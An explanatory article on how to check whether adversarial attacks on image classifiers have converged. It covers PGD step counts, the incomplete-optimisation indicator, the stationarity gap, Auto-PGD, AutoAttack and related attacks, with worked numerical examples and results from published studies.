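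Extra steps are least useful when the gradient is misleading. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence called k-winners-take-all, which its designers had tested with 20 to 40 steps. Running PGD for 400 steps did not fix the evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. The evaluators then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at every step. With this change, 100 steps reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

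### How recent papers report the check

Recent papers vary in how much evidence they give. *Attention Hijacking* and Durgule offer the loss curves described earlier. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, report a fuller check, in which they varied both steps and restarts. Their defence reuses attacked images from earlier rounds of adversarial training. These are their results for one CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8/255, in order of computing cost:

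| Attack | Gradient calculations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 52.23% |
| 200 steps, 1 start | 200 | 52.13% |
| 40 steps, 5 starts | 200 | 51.94% |
| 40 steps, 10 starts | 400 | 51.86% |
| 500 steps, 1 start | 500 | 52.10% |
| 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 51.82% |
| 1,000 steps, 1 start | 1,000 | 52.10% |

By the doubling test, this attack has converged. Doubling the steps from 500 to 1,000 changed nothing, and doubling the starts from 10 to 20 broke only 4 more of the 10,000 test images. Adding four starts broke 29 more images, while using the same amount of computation for 160 extra steps broke 10. Mahdi and colleagues conclude that the attack is performing about as well as it can and that their defence does not obscure its gradients.

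Their other results show how much a converged attack can still miss. On the main version of the model, which they trained for longer, the 40-step attack with five starts left 52.97% of images correctly classified. A 40-step attack using the margin objective instead of cross-entropy reduced this to 50.89%. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks by Croce and Hein, reduced it to 49.79%, which is 3.2 points below the five-start attack. The largest gain from extra steps or restarts in the table was only 0.4 points.

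Mahdi and colleagues use the AutoAttack figure as their main result, which matters because the choice of attack can change which defence looks better. Of the two older forms of adversarial training they also tested, MART leads TRADES by 52.71% to 51.72% under the 40-step attack with five starts, but trails it by 47.22% to 48.84% under AutoAttack.

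## How can convergence be measured on a single input?

The doubling test compares success rates across a whole test set, so it can miss an image that is still moving towards the threshold. To avoid this, evaluators can check each image separately. They can calculate how much of the attack's progress came in its last few steps, or use the gradient at the attack's final point to estimate how much further the objective could rise.

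### Progress in the last few steps

Pintor and colleagues measure late progress with their incomplete-optimisation indicator. It uses the best-so-far curve, which records the highest objective value the attack has reached by each step. If the objective values are 0.10, 0.80, 0.60, 1.20 and 1.10, the best-so-far values are 0.10, 0.80, 0.80, 1.20 and 1.20.

Write B⁽ᵗ⁾ for the value of this curve at step t, n for the total number of steps, and k for the number of final steps to examine. The indicator is

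D = (B⁽ⁿ⁾ − B⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾) / (B⁽ⁿ⁾ − B⁽⁰⁾).

D is the fraction of the attack's total gain that came in the last k steps. Pintor and colleagues set k to 10 and flag the input if D is 1% or more.

Suppose the objective is 0.10 at the start, 1.90 ten steps before the end and 1.93 at the end. The last ten steps contributed 0.03 of the total gain of 1.83, or 1.6%, so this input is flagged. On a plot with an axis from 0 to 2, those last ten steps would look flat. The recommended remedy is to repeat the attack on the flagged inputs with more steps or a larger step size.

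Because D is a ratio, multiplying the objective by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change D. The same threshold can therefore apply to models whose losses have very different sizes.

### Where the 1% comes from

Pintor and colleagues chose the threshold by calculating D for ten images in each of nine evaluations. Seven were of published defences, most of which they already knew to be badly tested, and two were of ordinary and adversarially trained networks with sound evaluations. The table gives the average D for each, with the number of steps in the evaluation as they describe it:

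| Evaluation | Steps | Average D |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 100 | 0.00% |
| Defensive distillation | 50 | 0.00% |
| JPEG compression | 100 | 0.00% |
| Ordinary network | 100 | 0.28% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 50 | 6.86% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 50 | 16.84% |
| Ensemble diversity | 10 | 100% |
| Random input transformations | 10 | 0.62% (disregarded) |
| k-winners-take-all | 50 | 4.35% (disregarded) |

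Pintor and colleagues disregard the last two rows because the loss of those models fluctuates too much for its gradients to be useful. None of the remaining averages falls between 0.28% and 6.86%, so any threshold in that range would separate them the same way. They chose a low one because they consider missing a flawed evaluation much worse than questioning a sound one.

An evaluation can have a low D and still be wrong. The tests of distillation and JPEG compression were both seriously wrong, but not because they used too few steps. With distillation, the gradients were zero, so the attack never moved.

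The averages also hide differences between images. For the ordinary network, D averaged 0.28% over ten images, with a standard deviation of 0.78 percentage points. Ten values below 1% can't vary that much, so at least one image must have been over the threshold. This makes no practical difference here because the attack fooled the network on every image, but it shows that a sound evaluation can produce a few flags.

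The evidence for the threshold is thin. It comes from ten images per model, and Pintor and colleagues then demonstrate the indicator on the same evaluations. They also ran it on six other robust image classifiers, two malware detectors and a network that recognises spoken words, and it raised no flags. But none of the attacks in these additional tests was known to have stopped too early, so the tests don't show how often the indicator would catch one that had.

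### Two attacks that had barely moved

The indicator was most useful on two defences whose designers had left the sign operation out of PGD. Without the sign operation, each pixel moves by the step size times its gradient entry, which can be tiny. If the entry is 0.001 and the step size is 0.01, the pixel moves by 0.00001 per step, or 0.0005 after 50 steps, which is less than 2% of a budget of 0.031.

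One of the two defences, Turning a Weakness into a Strength, tries to detect adversarial images by measuring how much the model's decision changes when the image changes slightly. Pintor and colleagues tested one of its detectors on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The original 50-step attack left it with 77% robust accuracy, and the indicator flagged 74% of the images. After they restored the sign operation and doubled the number of steps, robust accuracy fell to 1% and the indicator flagged only one image.

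If an attack gains the same amount at every step, D is k/n, which is 10/50 or 20% here. The measured average was 16.8%, so the attack had hardly slowed down when it stopped.

The other defence, Deep Neural Rejection, adds a class to the classifier for inputs that look suspicious. Four of its designers also co-wrote the indicator paper, and nobody had broken the defence before. Robust accuracy was 75% under the original attack, and the indicator flagged every image. Pintor and colleagues increased the number of steps and changed the objective so that the attack would no longer get stuck in the rejection class, which reduced robust accuracy to 3%.

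In both cases they changed two things at once, so the results don't show how much extra steps alone would have achieved. A larger step size would not necessarily have helped either. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) explain that PGD with raw gradients needs a large step to make progress, but a large step soon takes it out of the allowed region, and the projection then more or less stops it from moving.

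### Testing the indicator

Some values of D follow from the formula alone. If the attack has only ten steps and k is 10, the "last ten steps" are the whole attack, so D is 100% whenever there was any gain at all. This explains the value for ensemble diversity. The defence's ten-step evaluation was indeed far from finished, but a ten-step attack that had levelled off after three steps would also score 100%. (The random-transformation row doesn't fit this rule. If that attack really had ten steps, its average should be close to 100%, so the 0.62% probably comes from a longer run.)

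Very long attacks have the opposite problem. A steady climb over n steps gives D = 10/n, which drops below 1% when n exceeds 1,000. An attack that gains the same amount at each of 2,000 steps has a D of 0.5% and passes, although it isn't slowing down. Setting k to a fixed share of the run, such as the last tenth, would avoid both problems.

For runs of ordinary length, though, the indicator can detect slow progress that the doubling test misses. For example, the image whose margin rose by 0.001 per step has a D of 10%, 5% and 2.5% after 100, 200 and 400 steps, so the indicator flags it each time.

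A large gain at the start can make a small but decisive gain at the end look negligible. Suppose the margin is −12.0 at the start, −0.15 ten steps before the end and −0.05 at the end. The late gain is 0.10 out of 11.95, or 0.84%, so the image passes. But the margin is rising by 0.01 per step, and five more steps at that rate would bring it to the decision boundary.

The choice of objective can reverse this conclusion. For a model with two classes, a margin m corresponds to a cross-entropy of log(1 + eᵐ), so the same three points have cross-entropies of about 0.00, 0.62 and 0.67. The late gain is now 7.1% of the total, well over the threshold, even though the images, the model and the path of the attack are the same.

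For an evaluator who uses the margin, the distance to zero is more useful than a percentage. Dividing a remaining distance of 0.05 by the recent gain of 0.01 per step gives an estimate of five more steps. This is only an extrapolation, but it identifies the images on which a longer run could change the result. Images that the attack has already broken don't need a longer run. In their corrected test of random input transformations, Pintor and colleagues found flags on a few images that already fooled the model. More steps could raise the objective on those images, but not the number of successes.

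The result can also depend on whether the software follows the formula or the pseudo-code given by Pintor and colleagues. The formula divides only by the total gain of the best-so-far curve, while the pseudo-code divides by the full range of the original loss curve, including any dip below its starting value. If a margin starts at −3.0, falls to −6.0, climbs to −1.0 and makes its last 0.025 of progress in the final ten steps, the formula gives 0.025/2 = 1.25%, which is flagged, while the pseudo-code gives 0.025/5 = 0.5%, which passes.

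### The stationarity gap

The indicator uses only the attack's past. To estimate what the attack could still gain, an evaluator can use the gradient at the altered image x′. Near x′, the objective is approximately linear, so moving to another image z changes it by about ⟨z − x′, g⟩. Here g is the gradient at x′, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The stationarity gap is the largest such change over all the images the attacker is allowed to use:

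gap(x′) = max over allowed z of ⟨z − x′, g⟩.

It can't be negative, because z = x′ is always allowed and gives zero.

Optimisation researchers call this quantity the Frank-Wolfe gap, after an algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. Researchers in adversarial training usually call it FOSC, for first-order stationary condition, the name Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) gave it in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*.

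Finding a maximum over so many images sounds expensive, but for the ℓ∞ budget there is a simple formula. Write δ for the current change to the original image x, so that x′ = x + δ, and η for any other allowed change, so that z = x + η. Then

⟨z − x′, g⟩ = ⟨η, g⟩ − ⟨δ, g⟩.

Only the first term depends on η. It is a sum of terms ηᵢgᵢ, one for each pixel value, and the budget limits each ηᵢ separately to between −ε and ε. The largest possible value of ηᵢgᵢ is therefore ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by moving pixel value i all the way in the direction of its gradient. Adding these up gives ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. So

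gap = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩.

For two pixels with a budget of ε = 0.1 and a gradient of g = (3, −1), ε‖g‖₁ = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If the attack has stopped at δ = (0.1, 0.05), ⟨δ, g⟩ = 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 and the gap is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The first pixel is already at its limit. The whole gap comes from the second, which is at 0.05 but should be at −0.1, leaving it 0.15 to move at a slope of 1. At δ = (0.1, −0.1), with the same gradient, ⟨δ, g⟩ = 0.4 and the gap is 0.

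Each pixel contributes to the gap its slope multiplied by the distance it can still move in the useful direction. The gap is zero only if every pixel has zero slope or no room left to move in that direction. Wang and colleagues name two such cases: the gradient is zero everywhere, or every pixel is at the edge of the budget on the side its gradient points to. The gap is also zero when some pixels have zero slope and the rest are at that edge.

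The formula ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between black and white, because Wang and colleagues define the allowed region by the budget alone. In the first two-pixel example, where the attack ended at (128, 0), the budget would have let the second pixel fall by another 5 levels, at a slope of 0.05 per level. The formula therefore gives a gap of 0.25, although the pixel was already black and no permitted change could raise the margin. Multiplying each slope by the distance the pixel can actually move gives the correct gap, zero. The error could be large for images with many completely black or white pixels, such as MNIST digits.

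### Why the size of the gradient is not enough

As the first two-pixel example showed, the gradient can stay large even at the best permitted image. In the example with g = (3, −1), the gradient's length is about 3.16 at both stopping points, but only one of the attacks can still improve. For this reason, Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both reject the gradient's size as a test of convergence.

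The gradient's size also depends on the units. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 makes every gradient entry 255 times smaller, but the distances grow by the same factor, so the gap doesn't change. In *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, Lacoste-Julien (2016) says that the gap generalises the gradient's size to constrained problems, and that it is zero exactly at the stationary points, where no small permitted change improves the objective to first order.

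If the objective is concave over the allowed region, meaning that it never curves upwards, the attack can't gain more than the gap, because a concave function never rises above its linear approximation. An image with a margin of −0.20 and a gap of 0.15 would then be provably safe. Neural networks generally aren't concave. Lacoste-Julien notes that the guarantee still holds on any convex part of the region that contains the current point and on which the objective is concave, but it then limits only the gain available within that part.

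Even where the guarantee holds, it can be loose. It holds for the single-pixel example with a peak at 121.25, because that example is concave. At a = 120, the slope is 0.10 per level and the pixel can still rise by 8 levels, so the gap is 0.8, but the available gain is only 0.0625.

### How fast the gap should shrink

Theorems about how quickly the gap falls apply to particular algorithms, such as Frank-Wolfe. This algorithm finds the corner of the allowed region that looks best according to the gradient, then moves part of the way towards it. For the ℓ∞ budget, that corner is the original image plus ε times the sign of the gradient. The algorithm never leaves the region, so it needs no projection.

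For this algorithm, with suitably chosen step sizes, Lacoste-Julien proves that

smallest gap up to step t ≤ max(2h₀, C) / √(t + 1).

Here h₀ is the highest objective value in the region minus the value at the start. C measures how strongly the objective can curve, and it must be finite. The allowed region must be convex and bounded, as the ℓ∞ budget is.

Except in early steps where the gap may exceed C, each step raises the objective by at least gap²/(2C). The objective can't rise by more than h₀ in total, so the gap can't stay large for long. The bound on the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of gradient calculations. If h₀ = 2 and C = 4, it is 0.4 after 100 calculations and 0.04 after 10,000.

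*The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023) proves the same 1/√t rate for a fixed step size chosen according to the planned number of iterations. It also states that this rate is the best possible. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) gives a similar result for step sizes that adapt to the objective.

Chen and colleagues extend the theory to an attack that also uses momentum, averaging the current gradient with earlier ones. Their theorem requires the gradient to change smoothly. They concede that this is not true of neural networks in general, but cite evidence that batch normalisation, a common component, makes the loss smoother. Their bound rises with momentum and is about 2.6 times higher with 90% weight on earlier gradients than with none, although they report that momentum speeds up the attack in practice.

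On ImageNet, their attack fooled an undefended network on every test image after 4.8 steps on average, compared with 8.7 for PGD. But the experiment didn't measure the gap, so it doesn't test the theorem.

None of these theorems covers PGD with sign steps of a fixed size, the attack most evaluators use. Convergence rates exist for ordinary projected gradient methods, but Lacoste-Julien points out that they refer to slightly different measures of progress. Fixed-size sign steps can keep an attack from converging. In the single-pixel example, an attack with a step size of 2 jumps between 120 and 122 forever, and its gap alternates between 0.8 and 0.6.

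On the same run, the incomplete-optimisation indicator wrongly indicates that the attack has finished. The best-so-far curve reaches −0.0025 at the first step and never improves, so D is zero from the eleventh step onwards. But the gap shows that the pixel still has a nonzero gradient and room to move, and there is an adversarial example less than one level away.

### The gap during adversarial training

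Wang and colleagues introduced the gap to measure how well attacks converge during adversarial training.

They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD and attacked it with the same method. They then sorted the attacked test images with gaps between 0 and 0.1 into 20 groups by gap. The groups with smaller gaps had lower accuracy and higher average loss, and both relationships were roughly linear. They also plotted the gap and the loss at every step for 20 randomly chosen images. The gap fell consistently towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values.

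The gap is zero at every peak of the loss, so it has a known target, which the loss itself doesn't have. But a small gap doesn't mean that an attack is strong, because a single image can have several peaks of different heights. The correlation between groups doesn't show otherwise, because it compares different images.

In another experiment they trained models with 20-step attacks and varied the step size. The most robust models were trained with steps of a half or a quarter of the budget, and their training attacks had gaps more concentrated around zero. The loss distributions were almost the same for all step sizes, so measuring the loss would not have revealed the difference. When they instead varied the number of steps from 10 to 40, with a step size of a sixth of the budget, neither the gaps nor the models' robustness changed much. Twelve steps of that size can cross the allowed region,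 so most of these attacks had enough steps.

The gap also grew during training. Attacks converged easily at epoch 10 of 120 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but their gaps were much larger at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues suspected that strong attacks were harmful early on, so they replaced PGD with one-step FGSM for the first 20 epochs. With this change, the share of attacks late in training with a gap below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%, and the final model was more robust. Most of these late attacks still had not converged by this standard.

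This finding led to a training method that stops the attack on each image once that image's gap falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and decreases to zero by epoch 100. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the method raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 48.7%. Under an attack on the margin, accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, note that Wang and colleagues do not report shorter training times, even though attacks early in training can stop sooner. The approach was still in use in 2025, when *DAC-LoRA* applied a decreasing gap threshold while adapting an existing model to a new task with only a few examples.

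Wang and colleagues also prove that their training method converges, but the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave within the budget around every training image. Such a loss has only one peak there, so a small gap guarantees that the attack is close to it. The assumption is doubtful for real networks, because Mądry and colleagues had found many separate peaks around single images.

### A large gap as a warning

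The gap can reveal a problem that robust accuracy hides. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, using the TRADES method. They ran the same training several times, changing only the random seed. These are the results for two of the networks:

| Network | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
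|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 10.4% |

A developer who relied on PGD would have chosen the unstable network, which is about half as robust. Seven of ten runs with these settings had this kind of problem. During training, PGD accuracy fluctuated only slightly, but the gap rose sharply when a network became unstable.

When the average gap in an epoch exceeded a threshold, Li and colleagues added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. Over several seeds, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as for regular runs.

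They interpret a large gap as a sign that the loss surface is rugged, and argue for this using a single pixel. If the attack has enough steps to reach the edge of the budget and the gradient always points the same way, the pixel ends up at the edge and the gap is zero. So if the attack has enough steps but the gap is not zero, the gradient must have changed direction along the way.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measure changes of direction without using the gap. In a Frank-Wolfe attack that starts at the original image, the final perturbation is a weighted average of the gradient's signs at each step. A pixel ends up at the edge of the budget only if its sign never changes, so the length of the perturbation, as a fraction of the longest possible, shows how much the signs varied. With two equally weighted steps and a flip in 10% of the pixels, that fraction is √0.9, or about 95%.

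This measure detected a sudden collapse in robustness that can happen when developers train a model only on one-step attacks. It worked even with a two-step attack that fooled the model on just 16% of images. It would not work for PGD, because a large step size can push every pixel to the edge of its allowed range regardless of how much the gradient varies.

### Cost and blind spots

Neither the indicator nor the gap takes much extra computation. The indicator needs the objective at every step, which most attacks already calculate. The gap needs the gradient, which PGD already calculates at every image it visits except the last. Measuring the gap at the last image takes one more gradient calculation, about 1% extra for a 100-step attack. Li and colleagues also found that measuring the gap added very little computation to validation.

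The indicator and the gap differ more in what they require. The indicator requires the history of the run, so nobody can calculate it from finished adversarial images alone. The gap requires only the original image, the altered image and access to the model, so an outsider can use it to check someone else's attack. But the indicator also works for attacks that use only the model's scores, while the gap works for them only if someone estimates the gradient. If the attack returns its best image, the evaluator should measure the gap on that image, because the last image may have a different gap.

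The gap also lacks a standard threshold. It has the same units as the objective, so multiplying all of a model's logits by ten makes its margin gap ten times larger without changing any prediction. If the attack has failed to break an image, an evaluator using the margin can compare the gap with the margin's distance from zero. If the margin is −0.05 and the gap is 0.40, the evaluator has good reason to continue. If the gap is 0.02, the increase under the linear approximation is too small to change the result, although a curved objective might still increase by more.

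Neither measure shows whether there is a higher peak elsewhere. *Conditional Gradient Methods* notes that the gap is zero at every local optimum and is generally unrelated to the distance from the global one. The indicator D is also zero once an attack has settled on a peak, however low. On the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, attacks from 20 starting points found adversarial examples for images that had survived a single run. D and the gap may well have been zero for some of those images after the first run, in which case only another start could show that they were vulnerable.

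## Can an attack use these signals to correct itself?

As it runs, an attack already calculates most of the measurements described so far, so it can use them to change its own settings. The best-known attack that does this is Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It adjusts its step size according to how the objective is progressing, so the evaluator only has to choose the number of steps.

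### How Auto-PGD works

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. With a budget of 8 levels, the first step size is 16 levels, enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range in one step.

Each step also has some momentum. The attack first works out where an ordinary PGD step would take the image, which we can call z. It then goes three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous move:

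x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + 0.75 · (z − x⁽ᵗ⁾) + 0.25 · (x⁽ᵗ⁾ − x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) ].

Suppose a pixel has just moved from 120 to 124, the step size is 4, and the gradient now points down. PGD would move the pixel back to 120, but Auto-PGD moves it to 124 − 3 + 1 = 122, because its momentum reduces the jumping back and forth.

At certain checkpoints, the attack halves its step size if either of two conditions holds:

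1. The objective rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
2. The attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the objective has not reached a new high since then.

Whenever the attack halves the step size, it also returns to the best image it has found so far and continues from there.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. For a 100-step attack with a budget of 8, the schedule is:

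| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises needed to avoid condition 1 | Step size afterwards, if halved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625 |

Between steps 22 and 41, for example, 75% of 19 steps is 14.25, so 14 rises trigger a halving and 15 do not.

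The second condition detects cycles that the first one misses. If the objective repeatedly rises for four steps and then falls back to where it started in one step, it rises in 80% of the steps but reaches no new highs after the first cycle.

The earlier example with a single pixel shows the schedule at work. The pixel starts at 120, the margin peaks at 121.25, and PGD with a fixed step size of 2 never succeeds. Leaving out momentum to keep the arithmetic simple, Auto-PGD does this:

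| Steps | Step size | Pixel alternates between | Rises | Best margin so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 16 | 128 and 112 | 10 | −0.0425 |
| 23–41 | 8 | 128 and 120 | 9 | −0.0425 |
| 42–57 | 4 | 124 and 120 | 8 | −0.0425 |
| 58–70 | 2 | 122 and 120 | 7 | −0.0025 |
| 71–80 | 1 | 121 and 122 | 5 | +0.0175 |

There are too few rises at every checkpoint, so the step size keeps halving, and the attack succeeds at step 71. PGD with a fixed step size of 1 would have succeeded at the first step, but an evaluator would have needed to know to use that size. The large early steps are wasted here because there is only one peak. They are meant for models with many peaks, where the attack first has to find a good one.

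### Differences from a training schedule

Developers often use a similar rule in training, called a "reduce on plateau" schedule, which lowers the learning rate when the validation loss has not improved for a set number of epochs. Auto-PGD has no validation loss, so it uses the objective it is maximising. It also returns to its best point, whereas a training schedule normally continues from the current weights. Because every image is a separate problem, each one can have its own step size.

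With Auto-PGD, the doubling test requires two separate runs, because the attack's checkpoints depend on the planned number of steps. The first checkpoint comes at step 22 in a 100-step run but at step 44 in a 200-step run, so the first 100 steps of the longer run don't match the shorter run the way they would with a fixed step size.

The schedule can also flatten the end of the loss curve. If the attack halves its step size at every checkpoint, its last ten steps can move a pixel by only about 1.6 levels in total (again ignoring momentum), in a range 16 levels wide. The objective will probably change little over those steps, even if a better image exists elsewhere. A low value of the incomplete-optimisation indicator is therefore weaker evidence of convergence for Auto-PGD than for fixed-step PGD.

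### Does it beat a fixed step size?

Croce and Hein first compared PGD with momentum and Auto-PGD on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from a hundredth of the perturbation budget to twice that budget, and Auto-PGD in separate runs of 25 to 1,000 steps. Auto-PGD reached the highest average cross-entropy for every number of steps, and almost always the lowest robust accuracy. PGD tended to level off at a lower loss whatever the step size. When Auto-PGD was given more steps, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

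They then tested 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. On each, they ran six versions of PGD, using three step sizes with and without momentum, and gave every attack 100 steps and five starts. Their three objectives were cross-entropy, the margin and a new one called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is the margin divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is the true one, the margin is −2 and the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes the margin to −20 but leaves the DLR at −0.5.

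| Objective | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Models where Auto-PGD beat all six versions of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The averages differ by only one or two points, and the table compares Auto-PGD with the version of PGD that most often did best. An evaluator who picked a single step size in advance could do much worse on a particular model. Changing the objective from cross-entropy to the margin made a difference of over four points, more than changing the step-size rule did.

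Auto-PGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on models where the largest fixed step, twice the budget, worked best. On one such model, defended by feature scattering, Auto-PGD left 62.0% of images correctly classified and PGD with the largest step left 57.3%, both using cross-entropy. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so badly that large, almost random jumps work better than carefully increasing it. Auto-PGD shrinks its steps when the objective stops rising, which makes it weaker on these models.

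### AutoAttack

Since no single attack was best on every model, AutoAttack combines four with fixed settings. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps and no restarts.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the DLR, with nine runs of 100 steps. Each run aims for a different wrong class.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model instead of searching for the highest loss within a fixed budget. It also aims for nine wrong classes in turn.
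- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's scores, not its gradients, and stops after 5,000 queries.

On the model with feature scattering, these four attacks left 64.4%, 37.3%, 38.5% and 59.1% of images correctly classified, and the combination left 36.6%. The first two attacks used the same automatic step size, so the 27-point difference between them comes from the objective and the choice of target classes.

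The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. On its worst model it was less than 12 points behind the best attack. The worst gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.

### The same schedule with a different direction

Adjusting the step size changes how far an attack moves but not which way. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept Auto-PGD's schedule and changed the direction. They dropped the momentum term and instead mixed the gradient with the previous search direction before taking the sign:

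s⁽ᵗ⁾ = g⁽ᵗ⁾ + β · s⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾.

Here g⁽ᵗ⁾ is the current gradient and s⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ is the previous direction. The weight β depends on how the gradient has changed. With y = g⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − g⁽ᵗ⁾,

β = −⟨g⁽ᵗ⁾, y⟩ / ⟨s⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, y⟩.

If the gradient has not changed, computing β would mean dividing by zero, so the attack sets β to 0 and follows the gradient.

In an example with two pixels, the first gradient is (4, 1), which is also the first direction. If the next gradient is (−1, 2), then y = (5, −1) and β = 7/19, or about 0.37. The new direction is (−1, 2) + 0.37 · (4, 1), or about (0.47, 2.37). Both components are positive, so the first pixel keeps rising even though its gradient has turned negative. An attack that follows such directions explores more of the allowed region.

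Yamamura and colleagues tested both attacks on 64 models from RobustBench, using the margin, 100 steps and five starts. The conjugate-gradient attack broke more images on 63 of them. The difference was usually below one percentage point, but it was 6.1 points on a CIFAR-10 model trained with MMA. On about three quarters of the models, one run of the conjugate-gradient attack did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD. Each step took almost the same time in both attacks.

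A plateau in an attack's success curve can mislead, as it did on the MMA model. Auto-PGD's curve rose quickly and was almost flat early in the run, while the conjugate-gradient attack was still breaking new images at the end. An evaluator who trusted the flat curve would have preferred the weaker attack. Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 50.3%, the conjugate-gradient attack to 44.2%, and AutoAttack to 41.4%.

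Yamamura and colleagues attribute the improvement to differences in which wrong classes the attacks moved toward. The highest-scoring wrong class can change during a run. On CIFAR-10, it changed at least once for 42% of images under the conjugate-gradient attack, but only 1.4% under Auto-PGD. Among the images misclassified only under the conjugate-gradient attack, 96% ended with a different leading wrong class than under Auto-PGD. This is a correlation, but results from Croce and Hein support the explanation. On the MMA model, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left 50.3% of images correctly classified when it could move toward any wrong class, and 41.7% when it targeted nine wrong classes in turn.

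The timing of the improvement also matters. When Yamamura and colleagues used the new directions only until the first halving of the step size, then switched to ordinary gradients, the attack broke 55.8% of the MMA model's images, the same as using the new directions throughout. Reversing the order broke only 50.9%. So the early steps largely determined which images the attack would break, and measuring progress in the last few steps could not have revealed a poor start.

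### Spending steps where they might help

AutoAttack gives every surviving image the same number of steps. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* that this wastes computation on images that are unlikely to break. Their attack uses the results of each round of starts to plan the next.

The attack first learns which starting points work. Before each run, it gives every class a random weight between −1 and 1 and takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits. After the first round, it checks which weights came before successful attacks and favours weights with the same signs in later rounds. After five starts of 30 steps each, a defence called adversarial interpolation still classified 40.0% of images correctly when the attack used the learned signs, compared with 42.5% for random weights and 55.5% for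 reversed signs.

At the start of each new round, the attack also sorts the images by margin and stops attacking those with the lowest margins. It drops none in the first round, 10% in the second, 20% in the third, and so on up to 90% and finally 97%. The runs on the remaining images get longer, from 25 steps in the first round to 50 from the sixth onwards.

Liu and colleagues ran this on nearly 50 models and measured lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did on all of them, by about 0.1 points on average. It also needed, on average, 10.4 times fewer forward passes (computing the model's output) and 5.4 times fewer backward passes (computing the gradient).

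Much of the saving in forward passes comes from leaving out Square Attack. On the first model listed, 65.88% of 10,000 images survived AutoAttack. Each survivor used all 5,000 of Square Attack's queries, which accounts for about 33 million of AutoAttack's 51 million forward passes. Those queries partly guard against models with misleading gradients, so the two attacks do not offer quite the same protection.

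### What happens to slow images

An attack can safely drop an image it has already broken, but if it drops one because the objective is low, it may miss an image that would have broken later.

Liu and colleagues checked how risky this is by attacking five models for 2,000 steps, noting which images broke, and then repeating the attack to see how those images ranked along the way. The images that broke ranked higher than most of the others throughout, but after 100 steps they were only within the top 60%, and they reached the top 5% or higher much later. This is a reason to drop images gradually, as the attack does. By the time it has dropped 40%, the remaining images have had 130 steps each, not counting the steps used to find starting points.

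The study counts an image as hard if it survives 2,000 steps, so it can't show how many images would break after that. It also ranks images by the height of the objective and ignores how fast it is rising. Suppose one image has a margin stuck at −0.30 and another is at −0.60 but gaining 0.002 per step. The second would break after another 300 steps, but the attack would drop it first. Keeping it would not help much, because each new start loses the earlier progress and lasts at most 50 steps.

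Dropping images seems to help when the number of steps is limited. Liu and colleagues added the rule to four attacks that already used the learned starting points, and tested each on four models with 500 steps per image. The models' accuracy fell in all 16 cases, by 0.04 to 1.7 points. The attacks therefore gained more from the extra steps on promising images than they lost on the dropped ones, but the results don't show how many breakable images they dropped.

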